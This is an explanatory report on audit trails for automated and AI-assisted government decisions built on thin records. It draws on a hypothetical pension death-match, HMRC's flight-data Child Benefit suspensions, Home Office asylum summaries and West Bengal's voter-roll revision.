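# Audit trails for AI-assisted government decisions when administrative records are thin

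## How oversight of government decisions depends on records

An audit trail, in public administration, is the linked set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct how an agency reached a decision about a person. Governments need such trails more as they hand parts of their casework to software. In an AI-assisted decision, the software either makes the decision or produces a score, flag, summary or draft that an official acts on. Agencies use it to help decide who gets a benefit, whom to investigate and who stays on a register. Much of this software is "AI" only in a loose sense, and some of it just compares two lists. Many agencies also start from thin records, meaning files too incomplete, inaccurate or unexplained to support the decisions based on them.

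Lawyers call these decisions administrative. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the word to any decision that an authorised official makes under statutory or Crown powers and that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Granting a permit and refusing a benefit are both examples. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Because a person under investigation has lost nothing yet, an agency could wrongly suppose that it has decided nothing and need keep no record.

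In a hypothetical pension scheme that pays 400,000 people, software regularly compares the payment list with the national register of deaths. One month it finds a dead woman with the same name and birth year as Mrs K, one of the pensioners, treats the two women as one person, and stops Mrs K's pension. She finds out when the money does not arrive. The software does not use machine learning, but the scheme has still made an administrative decision in the full sense, because it has withheld money that Mrs K is legally entitled to.

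Mrs K can ask the scheme to look again, and another official may then review her file. The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, lists the outside routes that should also be open to her: a complaint to the ombudsman (an independent official who investigates public bodies), a tribunal or a court. A national audit office can examine the scheme without waiting for a complaint, and journalists or members of parliament can ask questions. Some tribunals decide the case afresh and can conclude that the pension should continue. Courts usually review decisions more narrowly. Under English law, judges generally ask whether the agency followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right outcome, as *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) explains.

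### Actors and forums

All of these routes rely on the agency's account of its own conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which much of the later work on algorithms builds on, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did to the forum. The forum can question that account and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen and audit offices can seldom punish anybody. They publish their findings, and a parliament or minister applies the pressure.

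The actor first informs the forum, which then questions the actor and passes judgment. A missing record disrupts the first stage. If the scheme kept no record of which death its software attributed to Mrs K, its staff cannot tell anyone, even if they want to. They can only give a tribunal a guess about what probably happened, and the tribunal has nothing to test it against.

Mrs K does not fit this model well, because she can question the scheme but cannot impose anything on it. Bovens doubted that even organised groups of clients and citizens had enough power to judge and sanction to count as full forums, and a single pensioner has less. In practice she has to take her case to a body that has that power, and she needs some information from the scheme to do so.

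Bovens separated political, legal, administrative, professional and social accountability, and pointed out that each kind of forum asks for different information and judges conduct by its own standards. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether the scheme has legal authority to stop a pension, while an audit office is more likely to ask how often the matching goes wrong.

The forums also face the problem of many hands. A registrar entered the death, a contractor may have written the matching rule, a manager accepted the rule, and perhaps an officer clicked through a list of pensions to stop. A forum can get around this by holding the whole organisation responsible. That is enough for Mrs K, who wants her pension back and need not care who erred, but an auditor who wants to stop the errors has to know whose choice caused them.

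The general public is a forum only in a weak sense. Bovens held that transparency is not enough for accountability, because no particular body has to scrutinise what an agency publishes. Public registers of government algorithms illustrate the problem. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a study which concluded that Canada's federal register lets people look up a system but gives them no means of challenging it. In Britain, the newsletter writer Sam Illingworth learned from the national register that caseworkers at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children, now receive an AI-written summary with each referral. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, put the volume at 1,200 cases a month and could find no published figure for how often the summaries are right.

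### The records an audit trail links

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system and records about it. Records from a system show its inputs, its users' actions and its outputs. Records about a system describe how an organisation commissioned, bought, built, tested and monitored it, and they include contracts, risk assessments, test data and staff manuals. An auditor could use records from the pension scheme's matching software to learn what it did on the night it stopped Mrs K's pension, and records about the software to learn what the scheme meant the matching to do. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records of a problem can make the fault appear to lie in the wrong place. If a log correctly lists a match but no document explains how the scheme chose its matching rule, the death register can appear to be at fault.

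An audit trail for a decision about a person has five parts. The case file holds everything the agency has on that person's case, including evidence, letters and notes. The event log holds the entries that software writes automatically about what it did and when. The decision record is a statement, made at the time, of what the agency decided, who decided it, on what evidence and under which rule. The system documents cover the software's design, purchase, testing and changes. The appeal record covers the person's objection, from what she submitted to what the agency changed afterwards. These parts make a trail only if a reader can get from one to another. For example, Mrs K's log entry has to lead to the version of the matching rule in force that night, and her appeal has to lead back to both.

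Brandes (2026) writes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome, but less often the step between them, which is the part that a decision record preserves. Brandes offers this as an observation, not a count, but there is a plausible reason for it. Software can write a log automatically, while Chappidi and colleagues class reasons with the records that a person must stop and enter because the machine cannot capture them. Sometimes nobody thought to keep the record. Cobbe and colleagues, who call a process "reviewable" when its stages leave adequate records, call this "unwitting opacity".

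Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's standard for Australian agencies, an outsider should be able to find out who made a decision, under what authority and how. The system should automatically generate a trail of the decision path, and a printout of the result is not enough.

### How software enters a decision

The oldest method is the fixed rule. A programmer turns a provision of law into an instruction, such as a formula for the weekly rate of a pension, and the computer applies it to the facts on file. Canada's directive excludes systems that only apply clear statutory criteria. The Government of Canada's example is a program that a regulation limits to people aged 18 or over. The exclusion makes sense if the worry is that machines will replace judgement, but a correctly coded age limit can still turn away an eligible person whose date of birth the agency has recorded wrongly. Rules also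 change, and an agency that overwrites last year's rule with this year's cannot show which one it applied.

Data matching compares two sets of records to find people whose entries conflict, such as a pensioner who also appears on a list of the dead. The software may treat two entries as the same person if they share an identity number or, where no number exists, a name and a year of birth. "Fuzzy" matching also accepts near agreement, such as two spellings of one surname. Mrs K's case shows why matching differs from applying a fixed rule, even when the code is just as simple. The law ends a pension at death, and applying that rule takes no judgement. But the software also made a finding of fact, based on two pieces of information, that Mrs K was the dead woman in the records. The number of such errors depends on how many people share a name and a birth year.

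A risk score is a number representing how likely something is, such as a claim being fraudulent. Staff may write the scoring table by hand, or a machine-learning model may derive it from past cases. The agency then picks a threshold and sends the cases above it to an investigator. The score often determines who comes under suspicion without deciding entitlement, and the officer who opens the file may see only a flag. Unless the agency keeps the score, the threshold and the input data, the claimant can contest the investigation's findings but not the reason for being chosen.

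Language models, the programs behind chatbots, affect government decisions mostly through text that officials read. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has piloted one that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved officials 23 minutes a case and that a sample of decisions showed no change in quality. But specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the result on quality applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple.

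All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries it produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report published that October and based on ministers' letters and freedom-of-information replies. Its publisher, Open Rights Group, campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. Of 203 summaries the department checked, 45 failed, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. This 22% failure rate is well above the pilot's, but the department has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two checks applied the same standard. Claimants may correct the transcript but never see the summary.

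The Home Office maintains that the tool cannot replace any part of the decision. The Government of Canada treats a summary that an officer uses to decide eligibility as partial automation, regardless of who signs the decision. The Canadian reading is safer for record-keeping. Suppose a summary omits a threat that the claimant described, and the official who relies on it leaves the threat out of the refusal. A reviewer who compares the refusal with the complete transcript in the case file will find the omission, but only a copy of the summary as the official read it would explain the mistake.

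It is unclear how much of this problem is specific to AI. American agencies must already compile a file of the information they considered, the alternatives they weighed and their reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI reasoning does not come in that readable form, so AI-assisted administration needs a new kind of record. That may be true for some uses of large models, but Cobbe and colleagues give grounds for doubting that it is true generally. A reviewer can mostly judge a machine-learning system without following its inner workings, by examining the factors its designers selected, the data they trained it on, the inputs in the case and the output on which the official relied.

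Many errors do not involve a model. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists what can go wrong in a government system, including poor training data, the inherent error rate of a probabilistic tool, program rules that misstate the law, false or incomplete data about the person, and an official who misreads the output. The last three could have occurred with a payroll program from the 1970s, and Mrs K's problem is of this older kind. Any clerk could follow the reasoning that stopped her pension, provided the scheme had kept the two entries that its software compared.

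### What Mrs K, a tribunal and an auditor need to see

Before her payment stops, Mrs K needs a letter telling her that the scheme believes she has died, that a computer match led it to think so, and how to object. Landau and colleagues want such a notice to include what a person must present to contest the decision. Mrs K can prove she is alive by walking into the office, but the clerk must also be satisfied that she is the pensioner on the list. If the scheme's file holds only a name and a year of birth, the dead woman's papers would match it just as well as hers. The letter should therefore also give particulars of the death attributed to her, such as its date and place, so that she might show that she collected her pension in person a month later or never lived in that town. Landau and colleagues add that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest a cut in benefits, because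 they cannot pay a lawyer and the process takes time away from work or from people they care for. Many people like Mrs K will give up if the notice leaves them to find out the reasons for the decision themselves.

A tribunal can easily establish that Mrs K is alive. It is harder to decide the arrears and whether the scheme was entitled to stop her money without asking her first. For those questions, the tribunal needs the original decision record, the two entries as they stood that day, the matching rule in force and the authority under which the scheme acted. Rerunning the software is no substitute, because if the registrar has since added a full date of birth to the dead woman's entry, the new run may find no match and leave the original decision unexplained. Landau and colleagues therefore ask agencies to keep versions of their systems that can reproduce past decisions. A court applying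 English principles would also use the old entries to check whether the scheme relied on factually wrong information, which those principles forbid. These records do not help if the scheme can choose which ones to hand over, so *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers must be guaranteed access to the record and that nobody should be able to set this guarantee aside.

Mrs K's case matters to an auditor because other pensioners may also have been wrongly recorded as dead. To estimate how many, an audit office needs every match the software made among the 400,000, along with what the scheme did to check each one and how many pensions it later restored. It also needs the system documents, to learn who decided that a name and a birth year were enough and whether anyone tested the rule on people known to be alive. A clerk can destroy evidence simply by correcting the error. If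 the clerk changes Mrs K's status from "deceased" to "active" and the database keeps only the current value, the auditor later finds a living pensioner with a gap in her payments and no record of the cause. Counting successful appeals would not make up for the missing records, because a pensioner who gave up looks the same in the scheme's data as one who died.

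## What makes an administrative record thin

An administrative record is thin when it cannot support the decision that rests on it, so whether a file is thin depends on what the agency means to do with it. The pension scheme's file on Mrs K held her name and year of birth. Both were correct, and for years they were enough to pay her, but they were not enough to tell her apart from a woman who had died. Similarly, an airline's passenger list may be a good reason to write to someone but a bad reason to stop their payments.

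On this definition every record is thin for some purpose. The term is still useful, because an agency must recheck whether its records are good enough each time it puts them to a new use. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran into this problem in 2025, when it stopped the Child Benefit of nearly 24,000 families because flight records suggested they had moved abroad. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error in Child Benefit payments* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament. Most of the real examples below come from that investigation.

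### Five kinds of thin record

A record can be thin because entries are missing. A computer can easily find a blank date of birth, but an entry that nobody made may leave no blank to find. If a pensioner dies and no relative reports it, the payment list looks the same as when she was alive. The Home Office checked Child Benefit claimants against flight records only, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry had a departure and no return, just like a family that had emigrated. An analyst needed to know that the data left out ferries to suspect a mistake.

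Other entries are complete but were collected for another purpose. Airlines must send the Home Office their passengers' details before travel, so the lists show who meant to fly, including people who then missed the plane or changed their plans. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Because the entries are accurate as a list of expected passengers, a reader can spot the trouble only by knowing their provenance, meaning where they came from, when, for what purpose and what has been done to them since. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a later section covers, had a similar flaw because it used yearly income figures from the tax office to judge what people had earned in each fortnight.

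An entry can also be right when a clerk makes it and wrong later. HMRC may take a claim for a newborn and then have no contact with the parent until the child turns 16, so its file can show a London address for a family that left ten years ago. A reader can tell that the entry is old only if it has a date, and the date doesn't show whether the facts have changed.

Mrs K's trouble came from a wrong link between two true entries in different databases. A reader can detect such a link from the data if the joined entries contradict each other, for example if she signed for a payment after the recorded date of death. Otherwise somebody has to check who she is. The National Audit Office lists travel records attached to the wrong people among the problems in HMRC's exercise. A link can also be missed, as happened to voters in West Bengal whose names were spelled differently on an old roll and a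 new one.

Finally, an entry may have no source or reason attached. If Mrs K's status is "deceased" and the file gives no register number, date or clerk's name, a reader can see that the source is missing but can't tell whether the entry is true. A scheme can easily prevent this by requiring the clerk to enter a source. Filling the gap later is much harder, since the clerk may have forgotten the reason or left.

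An agency that measures data quality by the share of fields filled in will therefore find blanks and unexplained entries but miss most other faults. The Home Office's passenger lists would probably score well on this measure. To find the other faults, the agency has to compare its file with an outside source, such as a second database or the claimant's own answer to a letter.

### How many of the flagged pensioners are alive

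Wrong links can put many living people on a list of the dead even when the error rate is low. Suppose that 4,000 of the scheme's 400,000 pensioners have died without anyone telling the scheme. The matching software finds 3,600 of them, but it also wrongly matches 0.5% of the 396,000 living pensioners, which is 1,980 people. Of the 5,580 names on the resulting list, 35% belong to living people. A manager who heard that the software was wrong about one living pensioner in 200 would probably not guess that about one in three of the people whose pensions it stopped were alive.

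This happens because the scheme has 99 living pensioners for every dead one. If the software wrongly matches a share *e* of the living, the share of flagged people who are alive is 396,000*e* / (396,000*e* + 3,600). The table shows this share for several error rates.

| Living pensioners wrongly matched | Living people flagged | Everyone flagged | Share of the flagged who are alive |
|---|---|---|---|
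| 0.1% | 396 | 3,996 | 10% |
| 0.25% | 990 | 4,590 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 1,980 | 5,580 | 35% |
| 1% | 3,960 | 7,560 | 52% |
| 2% | 7,920 | 11,520 | 69% |

Once the error rate passes about 0.9%, the living outnumber the dead on the list.

The share of flagged people who are alive rises as the scheme cleans up its payment list. Suppose it removes the 3,600 dead people, restores the living, and runs the software again the next month, when another 300 pensioners have died unreported. The software finds 270 of them. Mrs K still shares a name and a birth year with a dead woman, so the software flags her again along with the other 1,979 living people, and now 88% of the people it flags are alive. The scheme can avoid this if its staff recorded after the first run that these matches were false.

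Fuller entries would help too. If all 1,980 errors arise because two people share a name and a birth year, recording full dates of birth in both databases would leave only about one error in 365, or five or six people. That would not work if clerks had entered 1 January for everyone who did not know their birthday.

The scheme can find out how many flagged people are alive only by checking them, and it can find out about the 400 deaths the software missed only by checking people the software did not flag.

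### Child Benefit and the flight records

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and a claimant must normally live in the United Kingdom. HMRC estimated that fraud and error caused £270 million in overpayments in 2024–25, 2% of spending on the benefit. One of the most common causes was claimants moving abroad without telling HMRC, which had no reliable way of finding them. In 2021 it began talking to the Home Office about using passenger data. The Home Office advised that the data could not establish on their own where a person lived and should only be a starting point for enquiries.

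The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the sharing, requires a pilot, and HMRC ran one from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned those whose flights over the previous 12 months suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. Experienced HMRC staff then looked for reasons to drop people before contacting them. Their main check used Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct income tax from wages, because somebody still earning a wage in the UK had probably not emigrated. This check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches HMRC investigated. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 people and asked them for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

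The pilot is a real example of the pension arithmetic. Before the wider rollout, HMRC estimated that its enquiries would catch some eligible people, but fewer than 1% of all recipients. In the pilot, 1,938 people either kept their benefit after an enquiry or dropped out at the payroll check. Consistent with HMRC's estimate, they were just under 1% of the 200,000 people in the sample, but they made up 46% of the matches.

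HMRC then scaled the process up and changed it. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not free in time. It used temporary staff instead, and thought the check needed too much judgement for them. The workshop also approved a longer letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, because some people who move there keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. HMRC did not test this letter on anyone before using it. The letter ran to 14 pages, with 73 questions and demands for evidence such as payslips and a doctor's letter.

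Nobody decided on the remaining change, which extended the Home Office's matching from possible absences in the previous 12 months to those in the previous five years. The data-sharing agreement allowed this, and the proportion of claimants matched stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer window made it more likely that HMRC would question parents about a stay abroad that had ended before their child was born.

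A cross-government board oversees data sharing under the Act. It recommended the rollout after seeing results from a pilot that included the payroll check, but HMRC did not mention its plan to move the check. No rule required HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, though the board told the auditors it would expect to hear about major ones.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,000 in the week of 20 October, reaching a total of 23,794. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, and that they did so as they sent the first letter. Calls from claimants rose from 141 in the week of 8 September to 3,205 in the last week of October. HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong.

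Northern Ireland fared worst. Families there often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants (90%) had turned out to be eligible. An HMRC director general said in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. That may have been too few for anyone to see the pattern. But the lack of data on journeys through Ireland was documented, so somebody could have found the problem by reading the documentation.

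### Repairs and a second rollout

At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and ran a simpler payroll check on everyone whose payments it had suspended. This restored 5,327 payments by the middle of November. HMRC let other claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to answer, and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200.

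The missing payroll check accounts for only some of the wrongful suspensions. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 people at the start, it would still have suspended payments to about 18,500 others, of whom at least 8,829 (48%) were eligible. The equivalent figure in the pilot was 39%. Some of the gap may reflect the telephone calls, since the auditors thought that accepting a claimant's word had probably lowered the standard of proof. The payroll check also cannot clear people who are self-employed or out of work.

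HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the payroll check at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, and dropped Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It also excluded cases in which the child was born after the absence, and reserved the 70-question form for the few people who might need it. Most importantly, it now gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By 27 July, Marks reported, HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. The matching is no better at identifying emigrants than it was in the pilot, when HMRC found the claimant ineligible in 61% of enquiries. But flight data that were too thin to justify suspending a payment are adequate for opening an enquiry, because a wrong match now usually means answering a letter rather than losing income.

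### How many families lost payments they were owed

Officials and journalists have given very different numbers. Some of the differences arose because HMRC was still closing cases, and some because it had miscounted them. The next table compares the numbers of eligible claimants as first reported with the monthly series that Marks sent to MPs in September 2026.

| Position in | Eligible claimants, as first reported | Eligible claimants, in the September 2026 series |
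|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 14,100 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 |

The December figure caused most of the confusion. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that 17,048 families (71%) had proved eligible and 1,109 had so far proved ineligible. The trade press reported the figure, as did Big Issue's *HMRC mistakenly strips 17,000 parents of their child benefit*. HMRC withdrew it in March. Its staff had included cases that they screened at the outset but never opened, according to a summary of its letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks had also told MPs that 5,600 enquiries remained open, whereas the later series gives 10,000. The eligible count was too high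 by almost as much as the open count was too low, as one would expect if somebody had calculated the open cases by subtraction.

The other counts are easier to reconcile. The Detail's figure of 13,700 families came from HMRC and was correct at the time. The National Audit Office's 14,156 is the sum of 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible and 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) describes 23,000 families as "wrongly stripped", but that is roughly the number of enquiries, so it would be right only if every suspension was a mistake. The best current estimate is that about 14,400 of 23,800 families, or three in five, went without payments they were entitled to. HMRC has since paid them the arrears.

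About 9,300 claimants were ineligible on HMRC's latest count. The auditors' figure for April was lower, at 9,010, mainly because they counted as undecided 507 cases that HMRC had reopened at the claimant's request. Both totals are uncertain because HMRC ends the benefit of people who do not reply. Some of the 9,300 may only have failed to answer, and neither Marks nor the auditors say how many. In January Marks described the people with open enquiries as having ignored every letter and call, and so "deemed to have left the country". The number confirmed as eligible has risen by 1,600 since December, so some of the people still waiting then had not left.

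### HMRC's defence of the checks

Even so, HMRC has a good case for checking eligibility. Thousands of people were drawing a benefit they no longer qualified for, and some might have continued until their child turned 16. HMRC estimates that the pilot prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments and that the first rollout saved £60 million. It argued that the alternative, asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility periodically, would burden far more people. In January, when HMRC had confirmed only 5% of the claimants as ineligible, Marks told MPs that the figure would probably settle between 30% and 50%. It now stands at 39%. The National Audit Office urged HMRC not to let the experience deter it from trying new methods.

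The financial case has weakened, though. HMRC had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, a return of £14 for every pound spent. The £60 million is a gross figure, and HMRC had not yet worked out the cost of the repairs when the auditors reported. In September Marks expected total savings to fall short of the forecast and was considering using a longer period of travel data to recover some of the shortfall. This time HMRC would be lengthening the period deliberately, and Marks promised safeguards for people whose absence came before their claim.

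### What HMRC could not tell the auditors

HMRC could not say how many people had received the 14-page letter. It had sent the letter to everyone whose flights led to the European Economic Area, and it believed that these were the majority, but the way it stored the destinations made it hard to extract a count. It knew that it had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it could not give the average time it took to restore a payment. It also had no targets for how claimants experienced the process. HMRC pointed to a low level of complaints, but it tracked complaints about all its Child Benefit checks together, so a rise caused by the flight data could have been hard to see.

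The records also did not fully show what evidence had cleared people. In January 2026 a Treasury minister told Parliament in a written answer that HMRC could not fully separate claimants cleared by payroll records from those who had sent in proof (Parallel Parliament, *Child Benefit*, 2026). The National Audit Office later published a figure for the payroll check, the 5,327 above, from unaudited HMRC data. Without that breakdown, an observer could not have told how many families the check would have spared.

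The reason for moving the check is not well documented either. Marks told MPs that it was meant to streamline the process as it grew, while HMRC told the auditors that the main reason was a shortage of experienced staff. Both may be true. HMRC made no formal risk assessment in May 2025 that would show how its staff expected the change to affect eligible families.

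## Digital registers built over weak paper records

In public administration, leapfrogging means moving straight to digital systems without first building reliable paper or database records. The word recalls the spread of telephones, because many countries adopted mobile networks without ever wiring most of their villages. Paper administration tends to miss people who live far from an office, cannot read the forms or have never held a formal job. Supporters of leapfrogging hope it will make offices cheaper to run and also help governments find these people through a phone or a database, in some cases for the first time.

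An audit trail can go back only as far as the first record. When HMRC doubted a flight record, it could look for a payroll entry that an employer had made for other reasons. An agency that goes digital without first building reliable paper records often has no second source, and its new system may fill up with entries that look orderly but that nobody can trace to a reliable original. Election officials in India copied a paper roll from 2002 into a database and checked current voters against it. Brazil's pension agency automated its checks on a work register that omits much rural labour, while Togo had no register of the poor at all and estimated poverty from phone use.

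### West Bengal's 2002 roll becomes a database

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India announced a "Special Intensive Revision" of the country's voter lists to remove people who had died, moved or registered twice. The revision began in Bihar and extended to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal, where it used the 2002 roll as its reference point. Voters who could show that they or a relative appeared on that roll would not need to produce documents, while everyone else would need one of 13 specified papers. The Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, summed up the case for leapfrogging in October when he promised that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database".

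Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists who obtained internal Commission data and interviewed officials, many of them anonymous. The Commission did not answer their questions. On their account, software read the old rolls, most of them in Bangla, and then converted the names into English spelling. Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling station, typed in the details from the new forms, and a matching program compared these with the old rolls. The matching program used fixed rules, though the character recognition that read the old pages may have used machine learning. A senior state official told the journalists that nobody had tested the quality of the digitisation, and that it might be 95% accurate or 60%.

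The conversion into English caused errors even where the software had read the page correctly. Members of the Oraon community usually write the surname Xalxo in English, but the software turned the Bangla spelling into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. It also reported mismatches when a family had changed its surname from Chattopadhyay to Chatterjee, or from Sheikh to the common abbreviation Sk.

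The draft roll of 16 December left 3.2 million voters "unmapped", meaning the software had found neither them nor a relative in the 2002 roll. Officials began summoning them to hearings on 27 December. Two days later the state's chief electoral office admitted in an internal letter to "sporadic errors" in the conversion of the old rolls. It allowed local officers to check the printed roll and, if the name was there, tell the voter not to come. In those cases the error was in the digital copy, and officials could find it only because they still had the printed roll.

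The Commission then used the same software to look for "logical discrepancies" among the voters it *had* linked to the old roll. The link was supposed to spare these voters a hearing, but it became a reason to call them to one. The Reporters' Collective lists five rules, and the invented examples in the right-hand column show how an ordinary family could break each of them.

| The software flagged a voter if | A family it would flag |
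|---|---|
| More than six voters claimed the same ancestor | A man with seven children who all vote |
| The voter was under 15 or over 45 years younger than a parent | A father of 47 with a new baby |
| The voter was less than 40 years younger than a grandparent | A mother at 18 whose daughter had a child at 20 |
| The relative's name differed from the 2002 entry | A grandfather listed as Sheikh in one place and Sk in the other |
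| The voter's gender did not fit the name | A woman with a name that men also use |

The Supreme Court's order of 19 January 2026 in *Mostari Banu v. Election Commission of India* (2026) refers to an age difference of more than 50 years between voter and parent, not 45. The Commission may have changed the rule, or someone may have described it wrongly. The Collective's reporters had seen software features go on and off during the revision, sometimes in conflict with the legal order that established the revision. Without a dated copy of each version, a voter whose father was 47 when she was born cannot work out whether their age difference exceeded the limit in force on the day of her notice.

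The totals are just as hard to follow. By mid-December the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, 17% of the electorate, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, 41% of voters there. By 2 January the press was reporting 9.5 million for West Bengal, and the Commission had released no explanation of how it had resolved the rest. The Supreme Court's order of 19 January gives the number as about 13.6 million. These may be counts of different things, such as flags, unresolved flags and notices, and an auditor would need the list behind each total to find out.

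The Commission had reason to expect false alarms. In Bihar it had dropped a program for finding duplicate voters, telling the Supreme Court that the program's accuracy varied and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

In West Bengal the flags were concentrated in Malda and Murshidabad, Muslim-majority districts on the Bangladesh border that had had few unmapped voters. The spelling rule may explain some of this, since Mohammed is often shortened to Md and Sheikh to Sk, and the rule on ancestors affects large families more, wherever they live. Neither explanation shows intent. A count of flags by rule and district would help considerably to explain the pattern, but the Commission had published no such data when the Collective reported.

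### Thousands of notices a day

A flag alone did not remove a voter, because under Indian law an Electoral Registration Officer, the official responsible for one constituency's roll, has to doubt the voter's entry, call a hearing and decide. The Reporters' Collective interviewed two of these officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, who with a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over a ten-hour day, each would have 36 seconds per notice.

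The Commission argued before the Supreme Court that no notice was generated automatically, and that officers signed "after application of mind", using information from booth-level officers. A senior official in the state electoral office described the procedure differently to the Collective. The officer opened the Commission's application, saw how many notices it had prepared for one part of the constituency, and gave the command to print them. The official said that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree".

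Both descriptions may be true, since a person did press the button and sign the paper. A record of how many flagged voters each officer chose not to summon would be a better test of whether officers used their own judgment. The interviews suggest the number was small. Senior officials had told the press that local staff could settle minor errors without a hearing, but one booth-level officer in Kolkata had served every notice, even for a difference of one syllable, because he would not risk a mistake. Another thought he could have spared half the people summoned at his booth a hearing if he had been allowed to choose. These accounts are few, anonymous and from one state, though officials at several levels described much the same situation.

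Officers who wanted to use their judgement had no written guidance on what evidence would resolve a discrepancy flagged by the computer. District officials had asked the Commission for written instructions but had received none when the Collective published. By 24 January officials had prepared more than 15 million notices and delivered 9.5 million. About three million voters had attended a hearing, and the final roll was due on 14 February.

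### Lists, reasons and six million cases

On 19 January the Supreme Court directed officials to display the names of flagged voters in village council buildings, block offices and city ward offices, and gave people ten more days from then to respond. Voters could send a representative, including a political party's local agent. The official who took their documents or heard them could certify having done so, which would give voters some proof that they had turned up. The directions only required officials to display names, so voters did not necessarily learn which rule they had been flagged under.

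A month later the process had stalled because the Commission and the state government disagreed over whether the officers supplied by the state were senior enough to decide the cases. The Supreme Court's order of 20 February describes a "trust deficit" between the two sides. The Court used its special powers under Article 142 of the constitution to hand the undecided cases to serving and retired judges, with both sides' agreement.

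About 700 judicial officers, 200 of them from the neighbouring states of Odisha and Jharkhand, worked through holidays and Sundays. They had settled just over a million cases by 9 March, according to the Court's order of 10 March, and more than six million by the first week of April. That is about 200 cases per officer per day for six weeks. The Court rightly called this a "herculean task", but at that speed an officer working twelve hours a day had less than four minutes for each voter.

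The judges removed about 2.7 million people, 45% of those whose cases they decided. *Election Commission must allow 27 lakh voters in West Bengal to vote*, an article in the National Herald, a newspaper linked to the Congress party, reports that none of those removed appears to have received a reasoned order. Petitioners had made a similar complaint to the Supreme Court, which said on 1 April, and repeated in its order of 6 April, that people could raise the missing reasons on appeal. It asked the new appeal tribunals to review the full record of each case, including the judge's reasons, and to tell the parties those reasons. This helped anyone whose appeal was heard, but removed voters had to write their appeals before learning what they needed to answer. The remedy also assumed that the judges had recorded their reasons.

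The same order of 6 April required the Commission to publish a supplementary list that night, even though some decisions still lacked a digital signature. The judges got another day of access to the system to add the missing signatures. The Court also required local offices to issue a receipt for every appeal filed on paper, which matters to anyone who has to show months later that she appealed in time.

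West Bengal voted on 23 and 29 April. The 19 tribunals, headed by former senior judges, were due to start work on 13 April, and a removed voter could take part only if a tribunal restored her by 21 or 27 April, depending on the date of her poll. The Supreme Court refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. It reasoned that if an undecided appeal could restore a vote, an undecided objection could suspend one, and the state would be back where it was before the judges took over. The argument is consistent, but it treats wrongly excluding a voter as no worse than wrongly including one, and the ruling left nearly every appellant without a vote. Counsel for the state told the Court in April that the tribunals had decided 136 appeals out of nearly 2.7 million cases, Lokmat Times reported.

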